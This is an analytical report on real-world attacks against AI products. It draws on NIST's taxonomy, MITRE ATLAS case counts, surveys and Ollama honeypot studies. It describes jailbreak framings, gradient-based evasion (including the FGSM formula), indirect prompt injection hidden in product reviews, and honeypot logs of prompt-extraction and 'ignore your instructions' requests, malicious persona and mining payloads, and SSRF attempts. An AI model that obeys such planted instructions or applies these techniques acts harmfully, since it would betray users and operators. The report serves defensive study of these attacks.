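# What attackers actually do to AI products: the evidence from threat reports, incident repositories and honeypots

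## What counts as an attack on an AI product, and where does the evidence come from?

An attack on an AI product is a deliberate attempt to make the product misbehave, leak something its owner keeps private, or work for someone who has no right to use it. An AI product is a deployed system built on a machine-learning model, together with its application, servers and user accounts. This includes chatbots and coding assistants, as well as less visible systems such as spam filters, malware detectors and software that compares a selfie with a driving licence.

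The academic study of attacks on learning systems is called adversarial machine learning. It began in earnest in the 2000s with work on spam filters and has grown very large since. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports more than 11,354 references on a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024. Many of the attacks in that literature have happened only in research settings. Evidence of what real adversaries do comes mostly from companies that run AI products, security companies, and a few organisations that collect incidents.

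### The layers of a product

Suppose an online shop puts a customer-service agent on its website. An agent is a language model that can take actions through software as well as write replies. A customer asks where a parcel is; the agent looks up the order, answers, and can grant a refund up to some limit. An attacker could go after any of these parts:

- The model, which produces the replies. The shop probably rents it from a provider over the internet, though it could also download an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anybody may copy, and run that.
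- The application, the program around the model. It joins the shop's standing instructions (the system prompt) to the customer's message, passes both to the model, and turns the model's output into actions such as a refund.
- The servers, which run the application and the order database, and the model as well if the shop hosts its own.
- The accounts: customers' logins, employees' logins, and the secret key by which the provider knows whom to bill.
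- The outside text, which is whatever the agent reads that neither the shop nor the customer in the conversation wrote. Product reviews, a supplier's manual and a forwarded email all belong here.

Outside text is a weak point because language models take in instructions and data through one channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare this flaw to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form that expects a name. If someone hides an instruction in a product review, the model receives it as the same sort of input as the shop's own instructions and may follow it. The harm depends on the application. For example, a model that can only chat may embarrass the shop, while one that can issue refunds can lose it money.

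Authorities differ on how many of these layers to include. Vassilev and colleagues cover attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, and leave attacks on the platform that hosts a model to ordinary cybersecurity. MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains public catalogues of attackers' methods, uses a wider definition in ATLAS, its catalogue for AI systems. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) describes one ATLAS case, known as ShadowRay. Ray, a program for spreading AI computation over many machines, had an interface that lacked an authorisation check. For seven months unknown attackers used it to run their own jobs on other people's servers, steal information and mine cryptocurrency. They did not fool a model, so by the NIST definition this was ordinary hacking, but for the companies that owned the servers it was an attack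 on their AI product. The wider definition is better for comparing research with practice, because the narrow one excludes ordinary break-ins before anyone has counted them.

### The four academic families

Researchers usually sort attacks on learning systems into evasion, poisoning, extraction and privacy attacks.

Evasion means changing an input, without changing the model, so that the model misjudges it. For example, an attacker might alter a scam page so that a filter lets it through.

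Poisoning means tampering with training data, model files or stored memory so that a system later misbehaves. An attacker may install a backdoor, which makes the model behave normally until a particular trigger appears in the input.

Model extraction means copying a model's abilities by collecting its answers. It is called distillation when the attacker uses those answers to train another model. The attacker may want a cheap substitute for the product or a private copy for practicing other attacks.

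Privacy attacks extract information that the system should not reveal, such as passages of its training data. In membership inference, the attacker learns only whether a person's record was in the training set, but that alone can reveal a diagnosis if the data came from a study of patients with a rare disease.

Authors draw the boundaries between types of attack slightly differently. Vassilev and colleagues, for instance, classify extraction as a privacy attack and use "poisoning" for attacks during training.

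A gradient-based attack uses the model's own derivatives to calculate which change to the input will mislead it. Take an image classifier. To the model a picture is a list of numbers *x*, and a loss function *L*(*x*, *y*) measures how far the model's answer is from the correct label *y*. The derivative of *L* with respect to any one of those numbers gives the rate at which the error grows as that number goes up. Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters to make the error smaller. The attacker holds the parameters still and adjusts the picture to make the error larger. The Fast Gradient Sign Method, an early and simple version, does it in one step:

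*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*, *y*))

Here ∇ₓ*L* is the list of derivatives, the sign function keeps only whether each is positive or negative, and ε limits how much each number can change. When ε is small, the picture looks the same to a person, but the classifier's answer can change.

The calculation requires the model's parameters, known as white-box access, which few outsiders have to a commercial product. Black-box attackers can only send inputs and see the outputs. They can change an input slightly many times and estimate the derivatives from the changing scores. Recent black-box evasion methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. Attackers can also train a substitute model, compute gradients on that, and use the result against the real target, where it often works too. Attacks also transfer between language models. Researchers have used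 gradients on open-weight models to find strings of text that make the models stop refusing requests, and have then used those strings on closed models.

Language models also brought two kinds of attack that require no mathematics. In a jailbreak, the product's own user words a request so that the model does what its developers trained it to refuse, for example by framing it as a role-play or writing it in Morse code or in a language that the safety training hardly covered. In indirect prompt injection, a third party places instructions in a web page, email or file so that an AI system reading it obeys them, as with the hidden order in the product review. These injections often harm the user.

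### Sorting the cases

Published accounts of "AI attacks" mix together several things that should be counted separately, including attacks on an AI system and the use of one to attack somebody else. A fraudster who has a chatbot write a polite letter from a bank and sends it to pensioners has attacked the pensioners, while the chatbot worked as designed. If the chatbot refuses at first and he gets past the refusal with a jailbreak, he has also attacked the product, though the pensioners are still the real victims. Vassilev and colleagues allow for this in their scheme by adding "misuse enablement", the aim of getting past restrictions that the owner has placed on a generative system, to an attacker's traditional aims of putting a system out of action, corrupting its results and breaching its privacy. A provider's count of malicious accounts can easily include both sorts of fraudster.

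Attempts also need to be separated from successes, and success comes in degrees. If the shop's log holds ten thousand messages telling the agent to ignore its instructions, it is evidence of ten thousand attempts. The model may have complied in some of them, the application may have issued a refund in fewer, and the money may have reached someone in fewer still. Vassilev and colleagues report that the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020. That figure is a good measure of how many people tried, but it doesn't show how many of them got an account.

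Evidence also differs by whether it comes from an exercise, which researchers or testers carry out to show that an attack works, or an incident, which a real adversary causes. In 2020 Microsoft's red team, employees who test the company's systems by attacking them, targeted an internal model that allocated cloud resources. They queried it until they could build a working copy, searched the copy for inputs it mishandled, and used those inputs to make the original approve requests that it should have denied. The attack worked against a live system, but it was an exercise because Microsoft's own employees carried it out. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from a company that trains security analysts, opens with this exercise and later describes the catalogue's cases as "real attacks on real systems". Colter and colleagues are more careful and write of real-world attacks "or realistic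 red teaming exercises".

Much of the confusion over what counts as an attack comes from the word "real", which can describe the system or the adversary. Under the heading of evasion in the real world, Vassilev and colleagues list successful attacks on two commercial security products, Cylance's malware detector and Proofpoint's email protection. They then add that researchers carried out these attacks and that no attacks in the wild resulted. A reader who stops at the heading will wrongly count them as attacks by real adversaries.

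Finally, it matters who the attacker is. Security people write threat models, which describe who might attack a system, what they want and what they can do. The shop's agent would need several. Criminals want refunds, card numbers, or free use of the shop's account with the model provider. A state's intelligence service might want one particular customer's address, and would try to leave no trace. Competitors could want the agent's answers in bulk. Researchers want a publication or a bounty. Ordinary users want a discount, or a screenshot of the agent swearing, and can do a lot of damage without any plan. When Microsoft put its chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016, users fed it so much abuse that the company withdrew it in less than 24 hours.

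Some people fit none of these descriptions well. Colter and colleagues cite the X user Pliny the Prompter as an example of an attacker. He posts jailbreaks of the newest models and keeps a public collection of methods. He demonstrates jailbreaks as a researcher would, but the methods he publishes are ready for criminals to use.

### Where the evidence comes from

The most detailed evidence of misuse comes from the companies that run the models. Their staff investigate user accounts flagged by automated checks or outside tips, link related accounts through payment details and network addresses, close them, and describe some of the cases in a threat report. Only the provider has both what the user typed and what the model answered. But its staff can't see what happens to an answer once the user copies it elsewhere, and they learn nothing about people who run open-weight models on their own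 machines. The provider also chooses which cases to publish, and benefits from appearing vigilant. Readers rarely learn how many suspicious accounts the staff examined or how many they missed.

Security vendors have telemetry, the records their products collect on customers' computers, mail systems and networks. It is good for detecting server break-ins, malicious files and the use of stolen passwords, because vendors have recorded those for decades. It covers only paying customers and normally does not include conversations inside another company's chatbot. Vendors also sell protection against the attacks they count. That does not necessarily make their counts false, but a figure for "attacks blocked" counts attempts, and the vendor usually decides what qualifies as an attack.

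Web crawls and scans look for evidence that is publicly accessible. A crawler fetches millions of web pages and searches them for text aimed at AI systems, such as white text on a white background that tells a chatbot to recommend a certain product. A scan tries internet addresses one after another and lists the model servers that answer without a password. Both give researchers a known number of places searched, which is rare in this field. But a scan doesn't show whether anyone attacked the open servers it found, and a crawl doesn't show whether any AI system read and obeyed the planted text. Crawlers also can't reach private email or company documents. Search companies, security firms and academics all do this work, and all of them get publicity from reporting a large total.

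A honeypot is a decoy server with no legitimate users, set up to record whoever probes or attacks it. Almost every visit is therefore worth examining, and the operator can follow an intruder command by command. Even so, many visitors are automatic scanners, some of them run by other researchers. A honeypot attracts people who attack whatever they find. An attacker who wants one company's records will not come across it, and a careful intruder may recognise it and leave. It also records only attacks on the kind of system it imitates. The operators are mostly vendors and academics, for whom a quick, dramatic break-in makes a better publication than a month in which little happens.

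Incident repositories gather cases from many organisations and describe them in a common format. ATLAS breaks each case into steps, showing the order in which techniques were used. In September 2024 MITRE began a second scheme, through which trusted contributors exchange anonymised data on incidents. Colter and colleagues liken it to the systems that MITRE runs for software vulnerabilities and aviation safety. A repository can preserve more detail than a newspaper would print, but it omits incidents that victims did not notice or chose not to disclose. Its editors also look for cases that illustrate something new, so the number of entries under a technique does not show how common the technique is. The companies that contribute to ATLAS have interests too. The partners that Colter and colleagues list include banks, which want warnings, and security firms such as HiddenLayer. The same article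 presents a demonstration by HiddenLayer's own researchers, ransomware hidden inside an image-recognition model, as an example of a cutting-edge threat. More recently the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, the MITRE body behind this work, has added a filter for the maturity of techniques.

The last source of evidence is surveys of the people who build and defend AI products. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) is an academic study whose participants include practitioners. Interviewers can learn about incidents that a company would never publish, and about how a system is actually built, which outsiders tend to guess wrong. But the answers depend on what respondents remember, what they are willing to share, and what each of them means by "attack". Surveys commissioned by vendors deserve more suspicion than academic ones, because vendors can use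 the results in their sales material.

Nearly all of these sources record only attacks that somebody noticed. When a malicious email gets past a filter undetected, its log entry looks like that of any harmless email, so an investigator has no reason to open it. Noisy, clumsy and repeated attacks are therefore more likely to enter the evidence than quiet ones.

### The claim about gradients

The dispute behind this section dates from December 2022. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, a position paper by six researchers from universities and industry, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) observed that academics were publishing ever more powerful algorithmic attacks and matching defences. Yet "actual attackers use simple tactics to subvert ML-driven systems", they wrote, and for that reason security practitioners had not made defences against adversarial machine learning a priority.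 They supported the claim with three case studies, including one of scam pages that had evaded a commercial detector. The paper's website traces the idea to discussions around a July 2022 seminar on the security of machine learning at Dagstuhl, a German conference centre for computer science. They wrote there that they wanted to strengthen the connection between research and practice, and they did not propose giving up the research.

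Later papers have interpreted the claim differently. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses it to adjust a threat model. The paper attacks the detector with a gradient method, but accepts that a practical adversary, still patient and systematic, might instead try random changes and keep the best. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on systems that watch network traffic for intruders, goes much further. It credits Apruzzese and colleagues with the observation that there is no concrete evidence of any real attacker ever using gradients to evade intrusion detection, and counts this in favour of leaving such systems without a special defence. It also argues that outsiders cannot obtain a deployed detector's gradients or freely query it, and that network traffic has to obey so many rules that most calculated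 changes would be impossible to send.

The claim that attackers use simple tactics describes cases that somebody has examined. Three case studies cannot establish that no attacker has used gradients, because that claim also covers cases nobody caught. The sources that repeat the claim about simple tactics are also less independent than they look. Vassilev and colleagues cite the position paper's detector case as evidence that real evaders use simple methods, and Hyrum Anderson co-wrote both documents.

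## What do incident repositories and surveys record, and how much of it is real attack?

Most of the cases in ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue for AI systems, describe the work of researchers and testers, although security people usually turn to it for a list of real attacks. The July 2026 data file, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), contains 68 case studies. MITRE labels 39 of the 52 it has added since March 2023 as exercises and the other 13 as incidents.

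### How MITRE builds the catalogue

ATLAS follows the design of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of how intruders attack ordinary computer networks. ATLAS has 16 tactics at its top level, which are aims an attacker may have at a given moment, such as learning about the target, getting access to a model, or stealing data. Each tactic contains techniques, the methods for achieving that aim, and some techniques divide into sub-techniques. A case study is a chain of steps, and MITRE files each step under a technique and a tactic.

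In the Proofpoint exercise, researchers noticed that the company's email protection left its model's scores in message headers, a step that MITRE files under "Discovery". They sent many emails through the system to collect scores ("AI Model Access") and trained a copy of the model on the results ("AI Attack Staging"). Then they searched the copy for words that helped an email's score, such as "calculation", "asset" and "tyson", and words that hurt it, such as "software", "99" and "unsub". Finally, they wrote malicious emails that the real system scored well ("Impact"). A defender can use this list of steps to look for places where the attack could be stopped. Proofpoint, for example, could have stripped the scores from the headers. But MITRE uses the same format for demonstrations and crimes, so readers have to check the label to tell them apart.

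The mixture is deliberate, according to a MITRE (2023) leaflet about the catalogue. Outsiders can propose cases, and MITRE's staff also look for them with the companies in its Center for Threat-Informed Defense. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) credits that partnership with more than 20 new case studies, a simpler submission process and a move to monthly releases.

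Some of the companies that help to build ATLAS also supply its contents. HiddenLayer, Microsoft, Cato Networks and Fujitsu have been partners in the Center's work, and the security firm Zenity helped MITRE write a set of techniques concerning AI agents in 2025. These five companies carried out eight of the 39 exercises, alone or with others. Another five exercises come from a single security blog, Embrace the Red. The catalogue therefore leans towards what a fairly small group of people chose to investigate, though this doesn't make the demonstrations wrong.

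### From seven cases to 68

According to CyberDefenders, MITRE began the catalogue in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, working with Microsoft and others. MITRE's *Case Studies Page* for that first version described its entries as "real world attacks on production ML systems". MITRE chose them to cover a variety of attacks, kinds of machine-learning system, and people, from average users to fully equipped red teams.

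The page described seven cases and left an eighth to be written. Hostile outsiders were the attackers in only one of the seven, in which Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Microsoft's red team tested two of its own systems, and a team at Bosch attacked an internal Bosch device. Researchers evaded Proofpoint. A security researcher got into the code repository of Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, through a misconfigured server, and MITRE noted that he used no adversarial machine learning. In the last case, researchers rebuilt OpenAI's language model GPT-2 from public documentation before OpenAI had released the full version, which hardly counts as an attack on a system. MITRE itself started the habit of calling these cases real-world attacks.

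The ATLAS website opened with 13 cases, according to the release notes in MITRE's *June 2021* (2021), and MITRE's *October 2021* (2021) gives 15. Later totals can be worked out from the data file, where MITRE numbers cases in order from zero and gives each a creation date. The highest number in September 2025 was 32, which makes 33 cases and matches the figure for that month in MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). The creation dates are less reliable for 2024. Colter and colleagues listed ShadowRay among the cases published in September 2024, but its entry has a creation date of March 2025.

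Other organisations' totals are mostly right, though two of them need correcting:

- Trend Micro, a security company, wrote in May 2025 that MITRE had accepted only 31 case studies since 2020. The data file gives 32. The company may have taken the highest number, 31, for the total.
- Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 42 for version 5.1.0 of November 2025, which agrees with the data file.
- LatticeFlow AI's *MITRE / ATLAS* also gives 42, but for version 5.4.0 of February 2026, when the total was 52. Its figures for tactics, techniques and mitigations match those that Vectra AI gives for the older version, so they are probably out of date too.
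- EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, gives 57. That was correct from the end of March 2026 until MITRE added six more cases at the end of June. Another five in July brought the total to 68.

### Incidents and exercises

The growth since 2023 has come mainly from exercises, as a count of the labels in the data file shows:

| When MITRE added the cases | Incidents | Exercises | Added | Running total |
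|---|---|---|---|---|
| March to October 2023 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 22 |
| March to December 2025 | 8 | 15 | 23 | 45 |
| January to July 2026 | 4 | 19 | 23 | 68 |
| All three periods | 13 | 39 | 52 | |

The running total of 68 includes 16 older cases. Even if all 16 were incidents, exercises would still make up 39 of the 68, or 57 per cent. Researchers actually carried out seven of the first ten. The other three are the Tay case, a fraud against a tax authority's face check, and the uploading of altered ransomware samples that misled several vendors' classifiers. Researchers or testers were therefore responsible for at least 46 of the 68 cases, about two-thirds, and other people for at most 22.

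Vectra AI nevertheless refers to "42 real-world case studies", and EC-Council to 57. By the same counting method, researchers or testers carried out at least 27 of the 42 and at least 36 of the 57.

Trend Micro says the case it submitted to MITRE is based on a real-world data-poisoning attack on a cloud-hosted model, but MITRE labels it an exercise. Trend Micro's researchers had found more than 8,000 container registries, which are stores of packaged software, exposed to the internet. About 70 per cent allowed outsiders to write to them, and some held AI models. An attacker could have replaced one of those models with a tampered copy, but MITRE does not mention anyone doing so.

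In January 2026, as an exercise, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published a booby-trapped add-on for the AI assistant now called OpenClaw, and 16 users downloaded and ran it within eight hours. His code only displayed a warning. The exercise showed that strangers would install such an add-on, which a laboratory test could not have shown, but it does not show whether criminals were already trying the same thing.

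The 13 incidents are a mixed group. Four concern filters and identity checks:

- A man collected at least $3.4 million in California unemployment benefits by wearing the same wigs in forged licences and in selfies.
- Phishers altered brand logos to get past an image classifier.
- A criminal group sold a deepfake tool for passing the identity checks of cryptocurrency exchanges.
- Somebody hid an instruction to AI malware detectors inside a piece of malware.

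Three more concern software that developers download: malicious model files on the sharing site Hugging Face, a tampered release of an Amazon coding assistant, and a fake connector for an email service that sent its author copies of users' messages. In two others, criminals used stolen credentials to access commercial models. Another is ShadowRay, and in one more Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of copying the abilities of its Claude models through about 24,000 accounts. The last two are SesameOp and LAMEHUG, malicious programs that used language-model services to relay or write their commands. Their victims were the owners of the infected computers, so these two are attacks carried out with AI, and the other 11 are attacks on AI products.

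MITRE describes no actual harm in five of those 11. The phishers' logos fooled one model, but other parts of the system caught the pages. The deepfake tool was on sale, and MITRE sets out how a buyer could use it. Check Point found the malware, and its hidden instruction had no effect on the models the company tried it on. Amazon says the code in its assistant failed because of a syntax error. The files on Hugging Face would have given an attacker control of a computer that loaded them, but MITRE names nobody who loaded them. The remaining six are the benefits fraud, ShadowRay, the two cases of stolen credentials, the fake email connector and the copying of Claude. The evidence for the copying of Claude is Anthropic's own investigation.

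In 21 of the 39 exercises, researchers planted instructions in a web page, email, document or other material that an AI system would read. The only clear equivalent among the incidents is the malware with the hidden instruction, and it didn't work. Whoever tampered with Amazon's assistant also wrote instructions for an AI agent, but delivered them by changing the program itself. Criminals may seldom use indirect prompt injection, or victims may seldom notice it, and we can't tell which from the catalogue. None of MITRE's summaries of the 13 incidents mentions anyone calculating gradients.

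ATLAS is also a poor source of independent confirmation, because all 13 incidents are based on reports already published elsewhere. Security companies reported eight, counting Microsoft's incident-response team, which investigated SesameOp. The targeted companies reported four, and Ukraine's government computer emergency team reported one. The phishing entry cites the position paper by Apruzzese and colleagues as its main reference, so citing both as evidence that attackers use simple methods counts one case twice. MITRE dates the phishing incident to December 2022 but did not add it until September 2025, from a user's submission.

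A single entry can also represent more than one attack. One person committed the benefits fraud, while the case of the stolen cloud credentials represents a continuing trade with many buyers, yet they are each counted once.

### How well established is each technique?

In September 2025 MITRE ATLAS added a "Technique Maturity" field that applies the same distinction to methods. A technique is "Feasible" if it has worked in a research or academic setting. It is "Demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or similar demonstration on a realistic AI system. It is "Realized" if a threat actor has used it in a real incident against an AI system. In May 2026 Cunningham and Dotter announced a website filter that sorts the catalogue by these levels. Neither announcement includes the number of techniques at each level.

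MITRE sometimes rates a technique and its sub-techniques at different levels. It rates gathering public AI material about a target, such as its models, software and data, as Realized, but rates one sub-technique, collecting public datasets, as only Demonstrated. A defender who filters for Realized techniques could easily assume that attackers had used every sub-technique of a technique with that rating.

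The filter is still the best answer in ATLAS to the confusion over "real-world" cases, because defenders can use it to set aside methods that only researchers have tried. However, it does not measure frequency, because one incident is enough to make a technique Realized. A method that criminals use daily gets the same label as one that somebody tried once in 2021. The lower levels can also be out of date, since a technique stays at Demonstrated until somebody catches a criminal using it and MITRE hears about it.

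### The private reporting scheme

MITRE opened an incident-sharing scheme in September 2024 to reach cases that victims would not publish. Colter and colleagues think a report should cover the AI components affected, the system and its users, the attacker, and how the victim discovered the attack. MITRE stores this information in STIX, a standard format that security teams already use to share information about threats, so that members can load a report into their existing software.

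There is little public evidence of how much members use the scheme. In their May 2026 review of the project, Cunningham and Dotter reported the new techniques and case studies and a first "Rapid Response Report" on an emerging incident, but not how many incidents had been received or how many contributors had enrolled. All 13 recent incidents in the public catalogue have published sources, so none obviously began as a private report. Few organisations may have shared anything, or reports may have been kept confidential as promised.

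### Counting threats across several sources

To find which attacks dominate, Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, collect 93 threats, 26 from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from peer-reviewed papers. They also examine 854 machine-learning code repositories for vulnerabilities. They use software agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract from more than 300 articles the attackers' methods, the weaknesses they exploit, and the stage of a model's life at which they attack.

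The study mixes demonstrations with incidents. It describes its 26 ATLAS threats as "real-world incidents", but ATLAS has never contained that many real incidents. The catalogue held 27 cases in March 2025, and researchers or testers had carried out at least 16 of them. If the 26 threats correspond to cases in that set, at least 15 were demonstrations and at most 11 were incidents. Adding the 12 threats from the AI Incident Database gives at most 23 with an incident behind them, a quarter of the total, unless some of the academic papers also describe incidents.

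Foundjem and colleagues name gradient-based attacks, automated jailbreaking and the poisoning of jointly trained models among the dominant methods. But 55 of their 93 threats, or 59 per cent, come from academic papers, so "dominant" here largely means that researchers often write about these methods. The result therefore isn't evidence against the claim that real attackers use simple tactics. The classification is also open to doubt, because the paper gives GPT-2 as an example of a convolutional neural network, a design used mostly for images. GPT-2 is a transformer, the design behind today's chatbots.

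The AI Incident Database, the study's second source, records events in which an AI system allegedly harmed someone or nearly did, whether or not anyone attacked the system. It can include a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice by mistake, but would normally exclude a flaw that a researcher reports privately and the vendor fixes. ATLAS can include such a flaw but would normally exclude the chatbot's mistake.

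The two collections overlap. The database's Incident 731 concerns software packages whose names a chatbot had invented and which developers then downloaded thousands of times. MITRE links to that record from its own case on invented package names, which it labels an exercise by two security companies. Someone merging the collections would need to remove the duplicate and decide whether to count the case as an incident or an exercise. Neither collection alone gives a count of attacks on AI products, because the database includes harms that involved no attacker and ATLAS includes attackers who intended no harm.

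### Asking organisations directly

Survey answers depend on what respondents have noticed, and two of the ATLAS incidents show how much they can miss. In the months before researchers described the ShadowRay campaign, the owner of a hijacked server could honestly have reported no attacks on its AI systems. So could an agency that had paid benefits to a man disguised in a wig, because its records would show him as a verified applicant.

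The wording of a survey question can also change the answer. A company whose developers installed the tampered Amazon assistant in July 2025 received code written to wipe its computers and delete its cloud resources, but the code did not run. That company should answer yes if asked whether anyone had targeted its AI tools, and no if asked whether it had suffered a breach. A firm whose chatbot receives daily messages telling it to ignore its instructions could also answer yes to the first question without having lost anything. Unless a survey gives its exact question, readers can't tell which of these cases its percentage of organisations "attacked" includes.

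Better monitoring also produces more reported attacks. A bank that keeps every prompt and has staff to read them will find more attacks than a small firm that keeps no logs, even if the same people are attacking both. A rise in reports from one year to the next may show only that more companies have started looking. The choice of respondents can also skew a survey, since a security vendor that questions its own customers will hear from people who were already worried enough to buy protection.

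A more useful survey would ask what the attacker did in the most recent case, how the organisation found out and what it lost. The researcher could then sort the answers into attempts, successes and tests by the organisation's own staff. Few companies would want to answer in that much detail, and those with an embarrassing loss would probably be the least willing.

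## What happens to AI servers left open on the internet?

Honeypots can record attacks that surveys miss because the victim didn't notice or the company didn't admit to them. Several recent honeypots imitate Ollama, a free program people use to download open-weight models and run them on their own machines.

Ollama is easy to leave open by accident. Other software sends it web requests through port 11434, a numbered channel on the machine, and by default Ollama does not ask for a password. After an ordinary installation, it accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. But the official version for Docker, a system for packaging software, opens the port on every network connection, and many tutorials tell readers to do the same to reach the model from another device. Unless a firewall blocks the port, any stranger can then list the models, question them, delete them or download new ones.

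### Counting the open servers

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned port 11434 on every IPv4 address once a day from 14 February 2025 to 13 February 2026. They counted each address that replied as Ollama would, then requested its list of models and version number. Collection failed on three days, leaving 362 days of data.

Over the whole year, 152,137 different addresses appeared, but only 13,254 on an average day. The daily count started at 10,473, peaked at 16,821 in April 2025, dropped to about 11,500 by July and ended at 16,059. Of all the addresses, 26.4 per cent appeared on a single day, half on five days or fewer, and about a tenth on 90 days or more. Cloud companies often give a rented machine a new address when its owner restarts it, so the yearly total probably counts some servers several times. The daily figure is the right one for estimating how many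 open servers an attacker could find today. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the scanning company Censys, similarly found 175,000 hosts over 293 days, with a persistent core of 23,000 that produced most of the activity.

Some of the open servers are decoys. Censys' *Ollama Drama* compares the Ollama hosts on Amazon's network with those at Hetzner, a German hosting company. Over 70 per cent of the Amazon hosts had 49 or more services running, while no Hetzner host had more than 26. Few real servers run as many as 49 services, and Censys concluded that many of the Amazon hosts were honeypots. After excluding every host with more than 45 services, Censys counted about 10,600 open Ollama services.

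A well-made decoy would also pass the test that Xu and colleagues used. The most common version of Ollama they found over the year was 0.1.33, a 2024 release that lacks the fix for a serious flaw called Probllama. They interpret this as neglect, which is common. At most 2.9 per cent of the addresses that ran a version older than the fix for one of five known flaws had upgraded by the end of the year. But a honeypot operator might well report such a version to look vulnerable, so some of these servers could be decoys.

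### How a decoy works without a model

In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) describe Ollure, a honeypot they built at the Technical University of Denmark. It imitates Ollama's interface but has no model behind it, because a real model would have been expensive to run and an intruder might have used it, or its host machine, to do damage.

When a visitor asks Ollure which models it has, it returns a list that includes llama3.1:70b and mistral:7b, in Ollama's format. If the visitor asks one of these models a question, Ollure delays its reply, because an instant answer would look suspicious. Elzer and colleagues called each of Ollama's functions ten times, measured the delays and copied them. A reply takes between 2.1 and 2.9 seconds, plus more than 50 seconds if the visitor switches to a model that would not yet be in memory. A fake download of a model with eight billion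 parameters takes 512 seconds.

Ollure comes in two versions. The low-interaction version gives the same reply to every prompt, and its list of models never changes, whatever the visitor downloads or deletes. The medium-interaction version keeps track of each visitor until 30 minutes pass without a request, so a model the visitor has "downloaded" shows up in the list. It also has stock answers to common prompts and simple rules for doing sums and repeating phrases, so it replies "hi" to "Say hi".

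The team ran one copy of each version on DigitalOcean's cloud servers in Frankfurt and another on their university's network. All four copies ran for 84 days, from 29 June to 20 September 2026.

### What visitors sent

The four decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses. Of these requests, 79.36 per cent only read information about the models or the service, such as the model list or version number. About 19 per cent contained a prompt, and the remaining 1.4 per cent were attempts to download, create, upload or delete a model.

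A few visitors sent most of the traffic. The typical address sent a decoy two or three requests, but one sent 63,690, more than a fifth of the total for all four decoys. The two low-interaction decoys received 70 per cent of the requests, although about the same number of addresses found each version. The low-interaction decoy in the cloud recorded the most requests, 156,169, and the medium-interaction decoy at the university recorded the fewest, 20,465. Elzer and colleagues associate the difference with automated retries. A script may repeat its request if it gets the wrong answer to a sum. A honeypot's request count is a poor measure of the danger to a real server, since the counts for two decoys on the same port over the same weeks differed almost eightfold.

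The prompts were mostly trivial. Added together, the two functions that Ollama offers for text, "generate" for single prompts and "chat" for conversations, received the following:

| Kind of prompt | Example | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | "What is 7 multiplied by 8?" | 31,703 | 56.8% |
| Miscellaneous | "ping" | 7,186 | 12.9% |
| Repeating a word or number | "Reply with only this number" | 5,687 | 10.2% |
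| Questions about the model or system | "What model are you exactly?" | 4,148 | 7.4% |
| Greetings | "hi" | 2,988 | 5.4% |
| General knowledge and creative writing | "What is the capital of France?" | 2,008 | 3.6% |
| Reversing a string of letters | Reverse "qhzxrrg" | 1,536 | 2.8% |
| Harmful content | A recipe for methamphetamine | 19 | 0.03% |
| All others, including empty prompts | "Remember the word BANANA" | 544 | 1.0% |

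Arithmetic is even more common in "generate" requests alone, making up 31,639 of 52,994, or about 60 per cent. The visitors can't have wanted the answers, but a sum has one correct answer, so a script can use it to check quickly whether a working model is there. Reversing a random string is harder for a language model, so a correct reply may show that the model is a good one. Elzer and colleagues also think that most of these prompts were preliminary checks.

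The 19 requests for harmful content are 0.03 per cent of all prompts. There should have been many more if visitors mainly wanted answers that commercial chatbots refuse to give. Some interest in unrestricted models is clear from 501 requests to download "abliterated" models, whose parameters have been altered so that they no longer refuse. But even these visitors rarely went on to ask a harmful question.

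### The attempted break-ins

Some of the 1.4 per cent of requests that tried to manage models were real attempted attacks. Of the requests in this group, 3,832 were for model downloads. These came from only 45 addresses, and a single decoy received 3,593 of them. In 2,232 of the download requests, the model's name was an obvious test, such as one containing the words "nonexistent model probe". The sender probably wanted to know whether the server would accept commands from a stranger. Another 1,512 asked for real models.

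The more hostile requests put something other than a model's name in the name field. In 55 download requests, the name was a file path that led to cloud passwords, private keys or the machine's list of users. On a server with the right flaw, such a request can reveal which files exist. Other visitors tried server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send a request to an address the attacker cannot reach directly. A cloud machine can fetch its own temporary passwords from an internal address that is closed to outsiders, so a visitor told Ollure to "download a model" from that address. Ten download requests named internal addresses, and 31 download or upload requests named outside ones. Most of the outside addresses belonged to a public testing tool that records whether a server has contacted it, which both criminals and paid bug hunters can use.

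The function for creating a model received 121 requests from 16 addresses, some of which contained scripts to install XMRig, a program that mines cryptocurrency for whoever controls it. In 27 requests, the visitor tried to give a model new standing instructions to ask its users for a bitcoin donation to "deadbugz", which Elzer and colleagues call "begware". Somebody else tried to set up a persona called Drakonchik that would tell people it had a soul and recruit students for a research institute.

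Attacks through prompts were milder. The 4,148 questions about the model or system contained just 72 different wordings. Visitors mainly asked for the model's name and type, system prompt, settings and permissions. Some asked for passwords or project names, and visitors used another 138 prompts to try to get earlier users' messages. One visitor told the model in French to ignore its instructions and hand over the link to the "rick roll", an old internet prank. Others offered the model tools for reading and writing files, to see if it would act as an agent. None of these attempts could have worked, because Ollure had no model behind it and held no secrets.

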